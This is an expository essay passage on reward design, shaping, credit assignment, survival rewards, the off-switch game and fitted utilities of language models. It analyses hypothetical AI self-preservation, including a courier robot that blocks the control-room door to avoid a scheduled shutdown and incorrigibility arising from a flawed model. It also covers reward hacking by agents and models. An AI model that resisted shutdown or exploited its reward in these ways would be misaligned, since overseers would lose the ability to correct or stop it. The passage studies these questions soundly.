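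One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state. For the courier, the choice might be whether to take a noisy shortcut that exists on two floors. The hospital wants the robot to take the shortcut on exactly one floor, to share out the disturbance, and doesn't mind which. Let the reward for taking it be x on the first floor and y on the second. If taking it only on the first floor and taking it only on the second are both best plans, x must equal y. But then taking both shortcuts is better if x is positive, taking neither is better if x is negative, and all four plans are equally good if x is zero. So no choice of x and y makes only the two acceptable plans best. The same difficulty arises with "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is acceptable as long as the agent sticks to it.

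Some tasks become expressible if the designer lets acceptable plans differ in score, as long as each beats every unacceptable plan. Suppose the hospital wants the agent to take at most one of two shortcuts. If the agent loses one point per shortcut, taking neither ranks first, taking only one ranks second and taking both ranks last. All three acceptable plans then beat the unacceptable one.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. They write the task's requirements as linear inequalities and solve them. They used the method to test random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The proportion that rewards could express fell as the acceptable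 policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be peculiar to these tiny environments, but the results show that the impossible tasks aren't limited to a few contrived examples.

As with the alternating night routes, giving the agent a memory often solves the problem. A courier that records whether it has used a shortcut can receive +1 for the first use and −1 for the second. Bowling and colleagues show that memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the steady total. A reward based only on the choice can't produce that behaviour, because the right choice depends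 on the earlier result, but adding that result to the state fixes this.

Another example from Abel and colleagues concerns a state that the agent, Bob, never reaches. Alice cares what Bob would do there, but no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state, because both earn the same total. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of reward, because they assume that goals concern histories, and both policies lead to the same ones. But people care about how a machine would behave in cases that haven't come up. A hospital wants a robot that would stop for a patient on the floor, even if every corridor so far has been clear. To get such a robot through rewards, the hospital has to include such cases in the training.

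Adding memory does not help with preferences that break the original four axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a designer who writes down a reward assumes the goal satisfies all five axioms. They recommend considering other ways to state what an agent should do, including constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals. This is sensible advice, but an agent that has to act still needs a rule for when a constraint and a goal conflict.

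### Bonuses that cancel out

Even a reward that expresses the task perfectly may be hard to learn from. A courier agent that receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing otherwise may wander for a very long time before it makes its first one by luck. Engineers are therefore tempted to reward it for sub-goals as well, such as reaching the lift.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against rewarding an agent for reaching sub-goals. A designer should reward a chess program only for winning, and not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because the program might find a way to take pieces while losing the game. The reward should convey what the designer wants and leave the method to the agent.

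The standard warning about rewarding progress towards a goal comes from a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a distant goal. At one stage they rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. It learned to circle near the start, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. In a similar case from the same period, a simulated footballer rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

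In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonuses for the first three steps, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

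The potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the designer gives the final state a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. All plans that begin in the same state therefore lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. In tasks that never end, discounting shrinks the last state's term towards zero, so the result is the same.

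For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a lap that takes the rider five metres closer and then five metres back would earn 5 − 5 = 0, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's scheme rewarded the first half and did not penalise the second.

The same problem can arise with the courier. Suppose it receives 0.5 whenever it finishes charging. It can repeatedly charge and then drive about until the battery is low. After charging three times, it has earned 1.5, more than a delivery is worth. If a charged battery instead has a potential of 0.5 and a low one has a potential of 0, the courier gains 0.5 for charging and loses 0.5 when the charge runs down.

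Suppose the shift ends with the robot outside the ward, still holding the insulin, where the potential is 0.6. Unless the designer resets the potential to 0 when the shift ends, the robot keeps most of that 0.6 without having delivered anything.

The best potential for a state is its value from Bellman's equation. In the charging example, both the starting state and the state after charging have a value of 0.72. If the designer uses these values as potentials, charging earns 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, and leaving at once earns an expected 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32. The robot can then find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need the robot to learn anything, but the method is also useful when the designer can only guess them. A rough guess can speed up learning, and a bad one may slow it down without changing the best policy.

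Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in some environment. Such a bonus can still be harmless in practice, but its designer has to know the environment well enough to rule out the agent going in circles to collect it.

The guarantee applies to the best policy, which an agent with little time may never find. Niekum (2010) notes in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that such bonuses can be "learned away", because they have the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is. A reward that changes the problem can help a limited agent more, as the penalty for thirst did in the Hungry–Thirsty experiment.

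### Crediting the steps of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model may take dozens of steps to book a trip or repair a program, and often the only reliable score comes at the end. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times. It compares each attempt's final score with the group's average and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If an attempt fails because of one bad click, training therefore also discourages the good steps before it.

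Backward values may give a better way to divide credit among steps. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success at the start, 60% after a useful search, 20% after it deletes the wrong file and 0% when it gives up. If each step's credit is the change in the chance of success, the three steps get +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. These add up to −0.5, which is the final score of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.5. This is the shaping formula again, with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. The hard part is estimating those chances.

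In 2025, Lang Feng and colleagues introduced GiGPO, a method that uses an agent's attempts at a task to estimate how much credit each action deserves. It finds identical situations that several attempts reached, such as the same page of search results in an online shop, and compares what followed. Suppose three attempts reached that page, and the one that opened the first product succeeded while the two that clicked "next" failed. The method subtracts the average success rate, 1/3, from each result, so opening the product gets credit of 1 − 1/3 and clicking "next" gets 0 − 1/3. It adds this to the credit for the whole attempt and needs no extra runs. Feng and colleagues reported success rates more than 12 percentage points above GRPO's on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and more than 9 points above it on WebShop, a simulated shop.

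These are large gains for a change that needs little extra computation, but both tests use small artificial worlds in which the same situation often recurs word for word. If no two attempts reach the same situation, GiGPO has nothing to compare and gives the same credit as the older method. That is much more likely on the open web or in a long conversation, where two attempts soon diverge.

Another approach is to stop after a step, let a model finish the task several times from there and count the successes. With 30 steps and eight continuations each, one attempt requires 240 further partial runs, so developers usually train a second network, a *process reward model*, to predict the result. In January 2025, a team from Alibaba's Qwen project reported that, in mathematics, process reward models trained on such counts were worse at finding mistaken steps than those trained on judgements by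 people or by another language model. The counts can mislead because a model can reach the right answer after an error or fail after a correct step.

Whether that counts as a defect depends on what the designer wants. The success count is a fair estimate of a step's value for the model that completes the remaining steps. A mathematically wrong step can still have a high value if that model tends to correct itself or guess well. A designer who wants sound reasoning as well as right answers has to include soundness in the utility of the result, because backward calculation can't recover something that the final score ignores.

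Adding up the predicted scores can cause the same problem as with the bicycle that rode in circles. Jie Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that when they credited each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, training collapsed almost at once. The model learned to produce steps that scored well without solving the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so extra high-scoring steps add no credit and a bad step lowers the credit for the steps before it. With this rule, the model performed as well as one trained on final answers alone, in about 30% as many training steps.

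Designers can also write rewards for particular turns by hand. Siliang Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that could search Wikipedia before answering a question. When it was rewarded only for its final response, it failed to use the search tool and gave exactly the right answer 20% to 30% of the time. When it was also rewarded for the search turn, its tool calls always worked and exact answers rose to 50%. Rewarding searches is safe only if searching helps. An agent rewarded for every search, with no limit on how many it could make, would have a reason to keep searching after it had found the answer.

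DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models for its R1 model and gave them up. Its January 2025 report explained that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that the model can learn to exploit a learned scorer's errors. DeepSeek instead trained R1's reasoning mainly on checks of the final answer and its format. This works well when a program can check the answer and the model can make many attempts. It is less suited to tasks that take an agent hours, because each of those long attempts yields only one number.

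## Survival as a goal and as a sub-goal

Survival can affect a hospital courier robot's decisions in two ways. The hospital can make "stay operational" the goal itself, and someone then has to express that goal as numerical utilities. Or the hospital can ask only for deliveries, and survival becomes a sub-goal if the robot calculates that it can't make deliveries once it stops working.

### A reward for each step survived

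Suppose first that survival is the agent's only goal. The *survival probability* is the chance that the agent is still functioning after a stated number of steps, T. If utility is 1 when the agent is still functioning at that point and 0 otherwise, expected utility equals the survival probability. A planner with an accurate model of its environment can maximise this by working backwards from step T with Bellman's equation. This utility gives a learning agent much less guidance, because the agent receives only one number per life.

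Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived a reward for every step instead. Let p(s) be the chance that an agent in state s is still alive one step later. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on survives all T steps with probability

p(s₀) × p(s₁) × … × p(s_T−1).

Rewards add up, whereas these chances multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so Yoshida sets the reward for each step to

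r = ln p(s).

The reward is 0 when survival is certain and negative otherwise. Yoshida assumes that p(s) is never exactly 0. If it were, death would be certain and the penalty infinite, which would break the continuity axiom.

In his experiment, the chance of survival depends mainly on a battery level E between 0 and 100:

p = exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), so r = −(E − 60)²/1000.

The reward is −1.6 at a charge level of 20 and −1.225 at 25, so charging from 20 to 25 gains the agent 0.375. Charging from 60 to 65 loses it 0.025. Under this curve, a full battery is as dangerous as one at 20, with only a 20% chance of surviving the next step. This suits an animal that can overeat better than it suits a robot. A hospital would need its own curve, perhaps estimated from breakdown records.

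### Where the logarithm departs from survival

Along a single path, the rewards add up to exactly the logarithm of the survival chance. But a policy usually leads to many possible paths. Its survival probability is the average of their survival chances, while the reward makes the agent maximise the average of their logarithms. The average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so Yoshida's agent maximises only a lower bound. Compare two policies:

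| Policy | Survival chance on each path | Survival probability | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 on every path | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Uneven | 0.99 or 0.05, at even odds | 0.52 | −1.50 |

The uneven policy survives more often, but the reward strongly favours the steady one. The bound is exact only if all the paths a policy can produce have the same chance of survival. An engineer who uses this reward therefore makes the robot avoid terrible odds more than the goal of survival alone requires.

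Another discrepancy arises if the penalties stop at death. Yoshida's proof adds up the penalties for all T steps, even if the agent would have died before the last one, but training programs, including his, usually start a new episode when the agent dies. Suppose the robot's expected penalties for the rest of the night, after its next step, total 2. If it is sure to survive that step, its total is −2. If the step carries a 50% risk of death, the robot loses 0.69 and has a 50% chance of incurring the other 2, so its expected total is −1.69, which is higher than the total for the safe step. The engineer can prevent this by adding a penalty for death at least as large as any penalties the robot could avoid by dying.

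Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid that held one piece of food and one of poison. The agent's battery started at 60, lost 1 at each step and gained 5 from food. Eating poison halved the agent's chance of surviving that step. The agent didn't know at first which was which, and could read its battery only in bands of five. A random agent had a median lifespan of no more than 25 steps. The learning agent's median lifespan grew with training. It kept its battery close to 60, and the median amount of poison it ate was zero.

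Even a perfect agent would live only about 500 steps on average in this world. Food is never more than four moves away, so the agent could keep its battery between about 58 and 62, but its risk of death would still average about 0.2% per step. Yoshida compared his agent only with a random one, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent learns to survive better from the logarithm than from a plain reward of 1 for each step alive. He accepts that an agent may learn the same behaviour faster from other rewards.

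### Rewards for returning to a set point

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and water close to particular levels, called *set points*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's *drive*, D, as a measure of how far its body is from its set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

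r = D(before) − D(after).

With a set point of 60 and D = (E − 60)²/1000, where E is the battery level, charging from 20 to 25 again gains 0.375, and charging from 60 to 65 again loses 0.025. But Yoshida's agent is penalised according to its battery level at every step, whereas a set-point agent is rewarded or penalised only when the level changes.

If the agent ends at its set point, its discounted rewards add up to

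D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that when γ is below 1, the plan that earns the most reward is also the one with the smallest discounted total of deviations. It follows that if D equals −ln p, a set-point agent and a log-survival agent with the same discount factor rank all plans in the same way.

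Without discounting, the deviations between the first and last states cancel out, so the total set-point reward depends only on those two states, like a shaping bonus with no task reward. Suppose one plan takes the battery from 20 to 40 to 60, and another lets it fall from 20 to 5 before charging it to 60. Both earn 1.6 if γ is 1. If γ is 0.9, the first earns 1.56 and the second 1.30. Keramati and Gutkin see this as a reason why animals discount the future. But an agent penalised at every step for the deviation itself, as Yoshida's is, would prefer the first plan even without discounting. The argument therefore explains discounting only if brains reward changes in the deviation rather than its level.

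The theory accounts for some behaviour that looks wasteful. In one experiment, rats received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because a small deviation now prevented a larger one later. A courier robot would have a similar reason to charge beyond its usual level before a long night. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls a body *vulnerable* if a poor internal state makes recovery harder. A vulnerable courier would have another reason to charge more, since a robot that slows down as its battery drains may not reach the dock.

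Keramati and Gutkin also show that a simulated agent can learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them. Their agent started 30 units from its set point and never went further than 40 units from it in a million trials. However, each action moved the agent by only one unit, so it received a small warning with every step away from the set point, whereas a courier at the top of a staircase can fall in a single step without any such warning.

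An agent can't remove more drive than it has, so set-point rewards have a ceiling, which appears to be a safety feature. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this ceiling prevents cheating. A simulated agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also earned rewards for relieving three growing needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and the drive was the sum of their squares, so relief could earn at most 0.75 per episode. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the agent could earn more than that by solving the task.

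Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The best plan under the reward would have used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, but the agents failed to learn it and their choices stayed close to random. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for every run to succeed. Unmet needs never killed these agents, so the experiment concerns learning, not survival. But it suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on the ceiling if its courier can reset its own battery gauge.

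### Why evolution rewards more than offspring

Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet animals want food, warmth and status. *A computational model of affects* (Turkia, 2008) derives every goal of an agent from survival and reproduction, and treats utility as a measure of evolutionary fitness. This simple account is incomplete because it doesn't explain why animals want these things directly, when evolution could have given them a utility for descendants alone and left them to work out that eating helps them reproduce.

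Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why this would work badly. In their model, an animal can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a meal that is risky to reach. It succeeds, by living long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It sees only signals of p and q, and it may misread them. Success has a utility of 1, and evolution can attach an extra utility y to the act of eating. The animal eats if

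y + (its estimate of p) − (its estimate of q) > 0.

In one of the paper's examples, q is always 1/3 and p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The animal sees p exactly, but its signal about q is a random number, also uniform between 0 and 1, and it treats both signals as accurate. With y = 0, it succeeds 50% of the time. The best value of y, 1/3, raises this to 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for an animal that knew q. A taste for food therefore partly makes up for not knowing q.

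The best y corrects the animal's error in cases where it is nearly undecided, rather than its average error, because a small bonus doesn't change its choice in other cases. Nor does the best y measure how important food is. If the animal read its signals correctly, the best y would be 0 however vital the meal, because reasoning about the consequences would be enough. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that we can't go more than a few seconds without blinking, and that we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

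The same reasoning can make a utility depend on options the animal passes up. A hunter may know a lot about whether a particular hunt is dangerous, but little about whether a famine is coming. Its decision not to hunt is therefore more reliable than a decision to leave a steak that is already there. As a result, natural selection favours a hunter that finds it unpleasant to leave an available steak uneaten over one that finds all steak more attractive. People avoid the same discomfort when they put the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner.

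Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, use a different limitation to explain habit and envy. They assume that happiness has a lowest and a highest level, set here at 0 and 1, and that an animal can't distinguish options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. Suppose a gatherer can find from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, and must choose between a place that yields 50 on average and one that yields 60. If happiness rises evenly with fruit, the options differ in expected happiness by only 0.01, which may be too little to notice. Now suppose happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 55 pieces. If the yield at each place varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the gatherer finds at least 55 pieces 31% of the time at the poorer place and 69% at the better one, so expected happiness differs by 0.38.

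Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump is the best possible shape for a utility function in their model. To stay useful, the jump has to move with what the animal can expect, judging by its own past results and those of its neighbours. The same basket of fruit can therefore please someone after a bad season and disappoint her after a good one, or when her neighbours have done better. In this account, people care about relative success because they can learn from other people's success what to expect for themselves.

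Both models explain habits that psychologists had already described, so they show how such utilities could have evolved, but not that they evolved for these reasons. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) applies the same kind of argument to people's tendency to overestimate how much their choices will please them. In all three cases, evolution has the role of the engineer in the optimal reward problem. Caution is therefore needed when copying animal drives into machines, because a taste that corrects an animal's misjudgement would distort the choices of a robot that doesn't make the same mistake.

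### What "survive" leaves open

To calculate a survival probability, we must choose a number of steps, and the choice can change which plan is best. Suppose the courier has a 1% chance of breaking down for good each night. A workshop can reduce this risk to 0.1%, but the courier has a 2% chance of falling on the steep ramp there and being damaged beyond repair. Over one night, the survival probability is 99.0% if it stays away and 97.9% if it goes. Over ten nights, the figures are 90.4% and 97.0%. Going gives the better chance of survival over any period of three nights or more. Choosing an infinite period doesn't help us compare the plans, because the chance of surviving forever is zero under either nightly risk.

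The hospital also has to decide what is supposed to survive. If it is this particular machine, the robot has failed once a fall down the stairs destroys it. If it is the program and its memory, the robot can accept the fall as long as it has a recent backup. If it is the courier service, the robot should give up its last working wheel to repair a better robot. The same question arises for animals. Keramati and Gutkin note that an animal's survival may itself be a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves.

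A robot that pursues its own survival can also put others at risk. Two couriers share one charger, one with its battery at 20 and the other at 50. Five units of charge would raise the first robot's reward by 0.375 and the second's by 0.075 on Yoshida's scale. If each robot maximises only its own reward, the second has no reason to leave the charger. If both maximise the sum of the two rewards, the first robot charges. When the two risks are independent, that sum is the logarithm of the chance that both survive, so the goal becomes the survival of both robots rather than each robot's own. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, mention early work suggesting that agents which track each other's drives may come to help each other. The designer would have to add a term for the patients in the corridor by hand, because no survival curve for the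 robot includes them.

Maximising survival can also keep a robot from doing its work. If each trip carries a 0.1% risk of destruction and the dock is perfectly safe, a robot that maximises its survival never leaves the dock. People don't put survival strictly first. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, observes that hardly anyone would risk death to win two dollars instead of one, yet people accept the risk of driving every day to save time. His notes describe the same conflict for robots that have to deliver objects, avoid collisions and keep their batteries charged. Someone has to decide how much risk to a robot's survival is acceptable for the sake of its other goals.

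### Survival for the sake of other goals

A robot that wants only to make deliveries gets this exchange rate from its goal. Suppose it makes trips with a 0.1% risk each until one of them destroys it. On average it makes about 1,000 trips, whereas it makes none if it stays in the dock. It therefore goes out, and avoids danger only when that leads to more deliveries. Survival is now a sub-goal. Like a charged battery, it is worth

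V(still running) − V(switched off),

where V is the value of each state by the robot's final goal.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that this difference is positive for almost any goal. A chess-playing robot can't win games while it is off, so a sufficiently capable one would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even without a built-in fear of death, unless its designers had taken care to prevent this. By the same reasoning, he argued, such a system would also try to acquire resources and protect its utility function from change.

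A few numbers show what the argument depends on. The courier expects to make 30 deliveries tonight, but a technician plans to switch it off at midnight, after 15. It could block the door to the control room, which takes the time of two deliveries and leaves it with 28. Since 28 is more than 15, it blocks the door. Now change the details:

- If staff would probably notice and remove the robot before its first delivery, so that the plan works only 40% of the time, blocking the door is worth 11.2 and the robot accepts the shutdown. It would stop accepting it if the plan's chance of success rose above about 54%.
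- If a replacement robot would make 16 deliveries after midnight, and the utility function counts every delivery to the wards, the shutdown leads to 31 deliveries and the robot prefers it. If the function counts only the robot's own deliveries, the replacement makes no difference.
- If the robot has nothing left to deliver after midnight, staying on is worth nothing.

Self-preservation therefore follows from a goal together with facts about the world, not from the goal alone. In the first case, the robot's obedience is also not evidence that its goal is harmless.

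*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a formal version of the claim about "almost any goal". Suppose the courier can either switch off for good or stay on and settle permanently at one of three docks, and is so patient that only the reward of its final state matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the best plan is to stay on.

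The general theorem applies to two choices when the final situations available after one include a matching copy of those available after the other. Whatever the rewards are, shuffling them among the states favours the choice with more options at least as often as it favours the other. The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, a reward that depends on the state, and an agent that acts optimally. The version about final situations also requires a discount factor close to 1, because an impatient agent may care more about what happens soon than about where it ends up.

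A serious limit of the theorem is that it counts reward functions without measuring how likely training is to produce each one. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, and a hospital can deliberately choose one of the six orders in which "off" comes first. The count is still informative when the designers don't know what objective their robot has learned. It shows that they have to aim for a robot that accepts shutdown.

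The count also depends on how we describe the states. If we distinguish being off at the north dock, the south dock and the pharmacy, there are three ways to be off and three ways to be on, so the "on" states are no longer a majority. A defender can reply that a robot that stays on can usually switch itself off later, so staying on keeps all the "off" states available and adds others. This reply doesn't work if staying on now means staying on permanently.

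The counting argument also assumes that agents act optimally, but real agents make mistakes. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to many non-optimal decision procedures, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the wider claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using agents whose desires are drawn at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options open later, and towards keeping one's present desires, but no separate bias towards self-preservation. On his account, such an agent protects itself when survival keeps options open, which is common but far from universal.

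### The off-switch game

Unlike the robots discussed so far, a robot in an assistance game doesn't know its utility function. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) when this uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept being switched off.

The courier is considering a shortcut through the day room. The shortcut is worth either +10 or −10 to the nurse, depending on whether patients are asleep there, and she knows which. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth +10. It has three choices:

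- If it goes at once, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the utility is 0.
- If it announces its plan and waits, the nurse lets it go when the shortcut helps and switches it off when it harms. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot waits and leaves the switch alone because the nurse will use it only when being off is better by the utility function they share. In general, if the plan has utility U, being off has utility 0, and the nurse never makes mistakes, then the expected utility of waiting is the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0. That can't be less than the expected value of U, or less than 0, so waiting is never worse than going ahead with the plan or switching off. It is strictly better than both when the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

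Now suppose that the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability e, perhaps because she misheard which room the robot meant. With a belief of 60%, waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats going at once only if e is below 40%. The tolerance shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's belief that the shortcut helps | Go at once | Wait, if the nurse never errs | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
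|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

With these payoffs, the robot accepts the switch only if the nurse is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own plan. If waiting reduces the payoff, the nurse must be even more reliable. For example, if an interruption reduces the payoff by 0.5, a robot that is 95% confident in its plan gains nothing by waiting, even for a nurse who never errs.

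The robot will normally become more confident as it learns what she wants. This is dangerous if its beliefs are wrong, but would do no harm if they were always accurate, because it would then overrule her only when she was probably mistaken by her own standards. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in the robot's model can make it ignore a shutdown command. For example, if its programmers left out the possibility that patients sleep in the day room, the robot has to find another explanation for the nurse's hand on the switch, and may conclude that she has made a mistake. This argument gives the least protection when the programmers got something wrong, which is mainly when people want an off switch.

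Sven Neth adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that a robot might not value learning if it doesn't follow expected utility theory. It also might not be certain that it will learn what the human really prefers, because it has to infer preferences from behaviour, and pressing a switch is one more action to interpret.

The result also requires that the robot gets no utility from staying on for its own sake. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus b for being operational at the end of the shift. At a belief of 60% and with a nurse who never errs, going at once is worth 2 + b. Waiting is worth 6 + 0.6b, because there is a 40% chance that she switches the robot off. Waiting is better only if b is below 10. A bonus as large as the benefit of the shortcut therefore removes the robot's reason to wait for her decision, even though the robot is as uncertain as before about what she wants.

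## Preferences and self-preservation in trained language models

A language model's developers choose its training data and rewards, but the objective it learns can differ from the one they intended. Some researchers try to identify the learned objective by fitting utilities to the answers the model gives when asked to choose between outcomes. Others watch what it does when obeying an instruction would shut it down. The test of either method is whether its results predict the model's behaviour in new situations.

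### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to language models from 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model saw two outcomes, labelled A and B, and had to answer with only the letter of the one it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any preference for a letter.

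Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers used a *random-utility model*. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a fresh draw from a bell curve each time, with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If x's mean is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it chooses x 84% of the time. Like the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, this formula infers the size of a preference from how consistently the model chooses.

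Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the choices were coherent. They measured how decisively a model chose across repetitions and orders, as a sign of completeness, and found that more capable models were more decisive. This measure is imperfect because an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent. To test transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices formed a cycle. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

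The researchers also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. A simple formula could estimate a large model's utilities fairly well from its internal activity. The model therefore contains information about its utilities, though it may not use that information when it acts.

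### Exchange rates and a simulated citizens' assembly

To estimate how a model would trade one good for another, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to its utilities for N units of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

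A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference, because logarithmic curves flatten quickly. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten. But if the variances of the two outcomes add to 1, the model would choose to save Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives only 68% of the time. I invented these values of a and b to illustrate why an exchange rate should be reported with the underlying choice probabilities.

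Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by retraining Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly would. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same year, simulated six Americans with profiles drawn from census data and a randomly assigned political party. Each citizen voted, and the small model learned to match the proportions of votes. On questions held back from training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

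The method changed the model's answers, but it trained the model to match another language model's guess at how Americans would vote. It also left out discussion, which is a large part of the reason for holding a real assembly. After retraining, the model agreed more closely with the simulated assembly on forced choices, but the share of open questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The fitted utilities therefore didn't become a better guide to the model's free answers.

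### Order, wording and a neutral answer

GPT-4o sometimes chose option A regardless of which outcome was labelled A. For example, when the options were $3,000 and a car, it chose A in either order. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated A as indifference, so they average over both orders and count the result as an even split. This averaging improves the fit of the utilities, which supports their interpretation.

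But GPT-4o might instead have been unable to compare the two options, in which case $3,100 might not have settled the choice either. The three sums are too far apart to distinguish the two cases.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and question wordings, and after long passages of software code. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, March 2025) found much less stability in the cultural values of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the possible answers to 180 survey questions, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries' populations.

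The two findings are compatible because a correlation across very different outcomes can stay high even if choices between similar outcomes keep changing. Rewording a question is unlikely to make a model rank an asteroid strike above a kayak, but it could easily change how the model orders two countries.

Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives in 11 countries. When GPT-4o had to choose, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so for every pair of countries.

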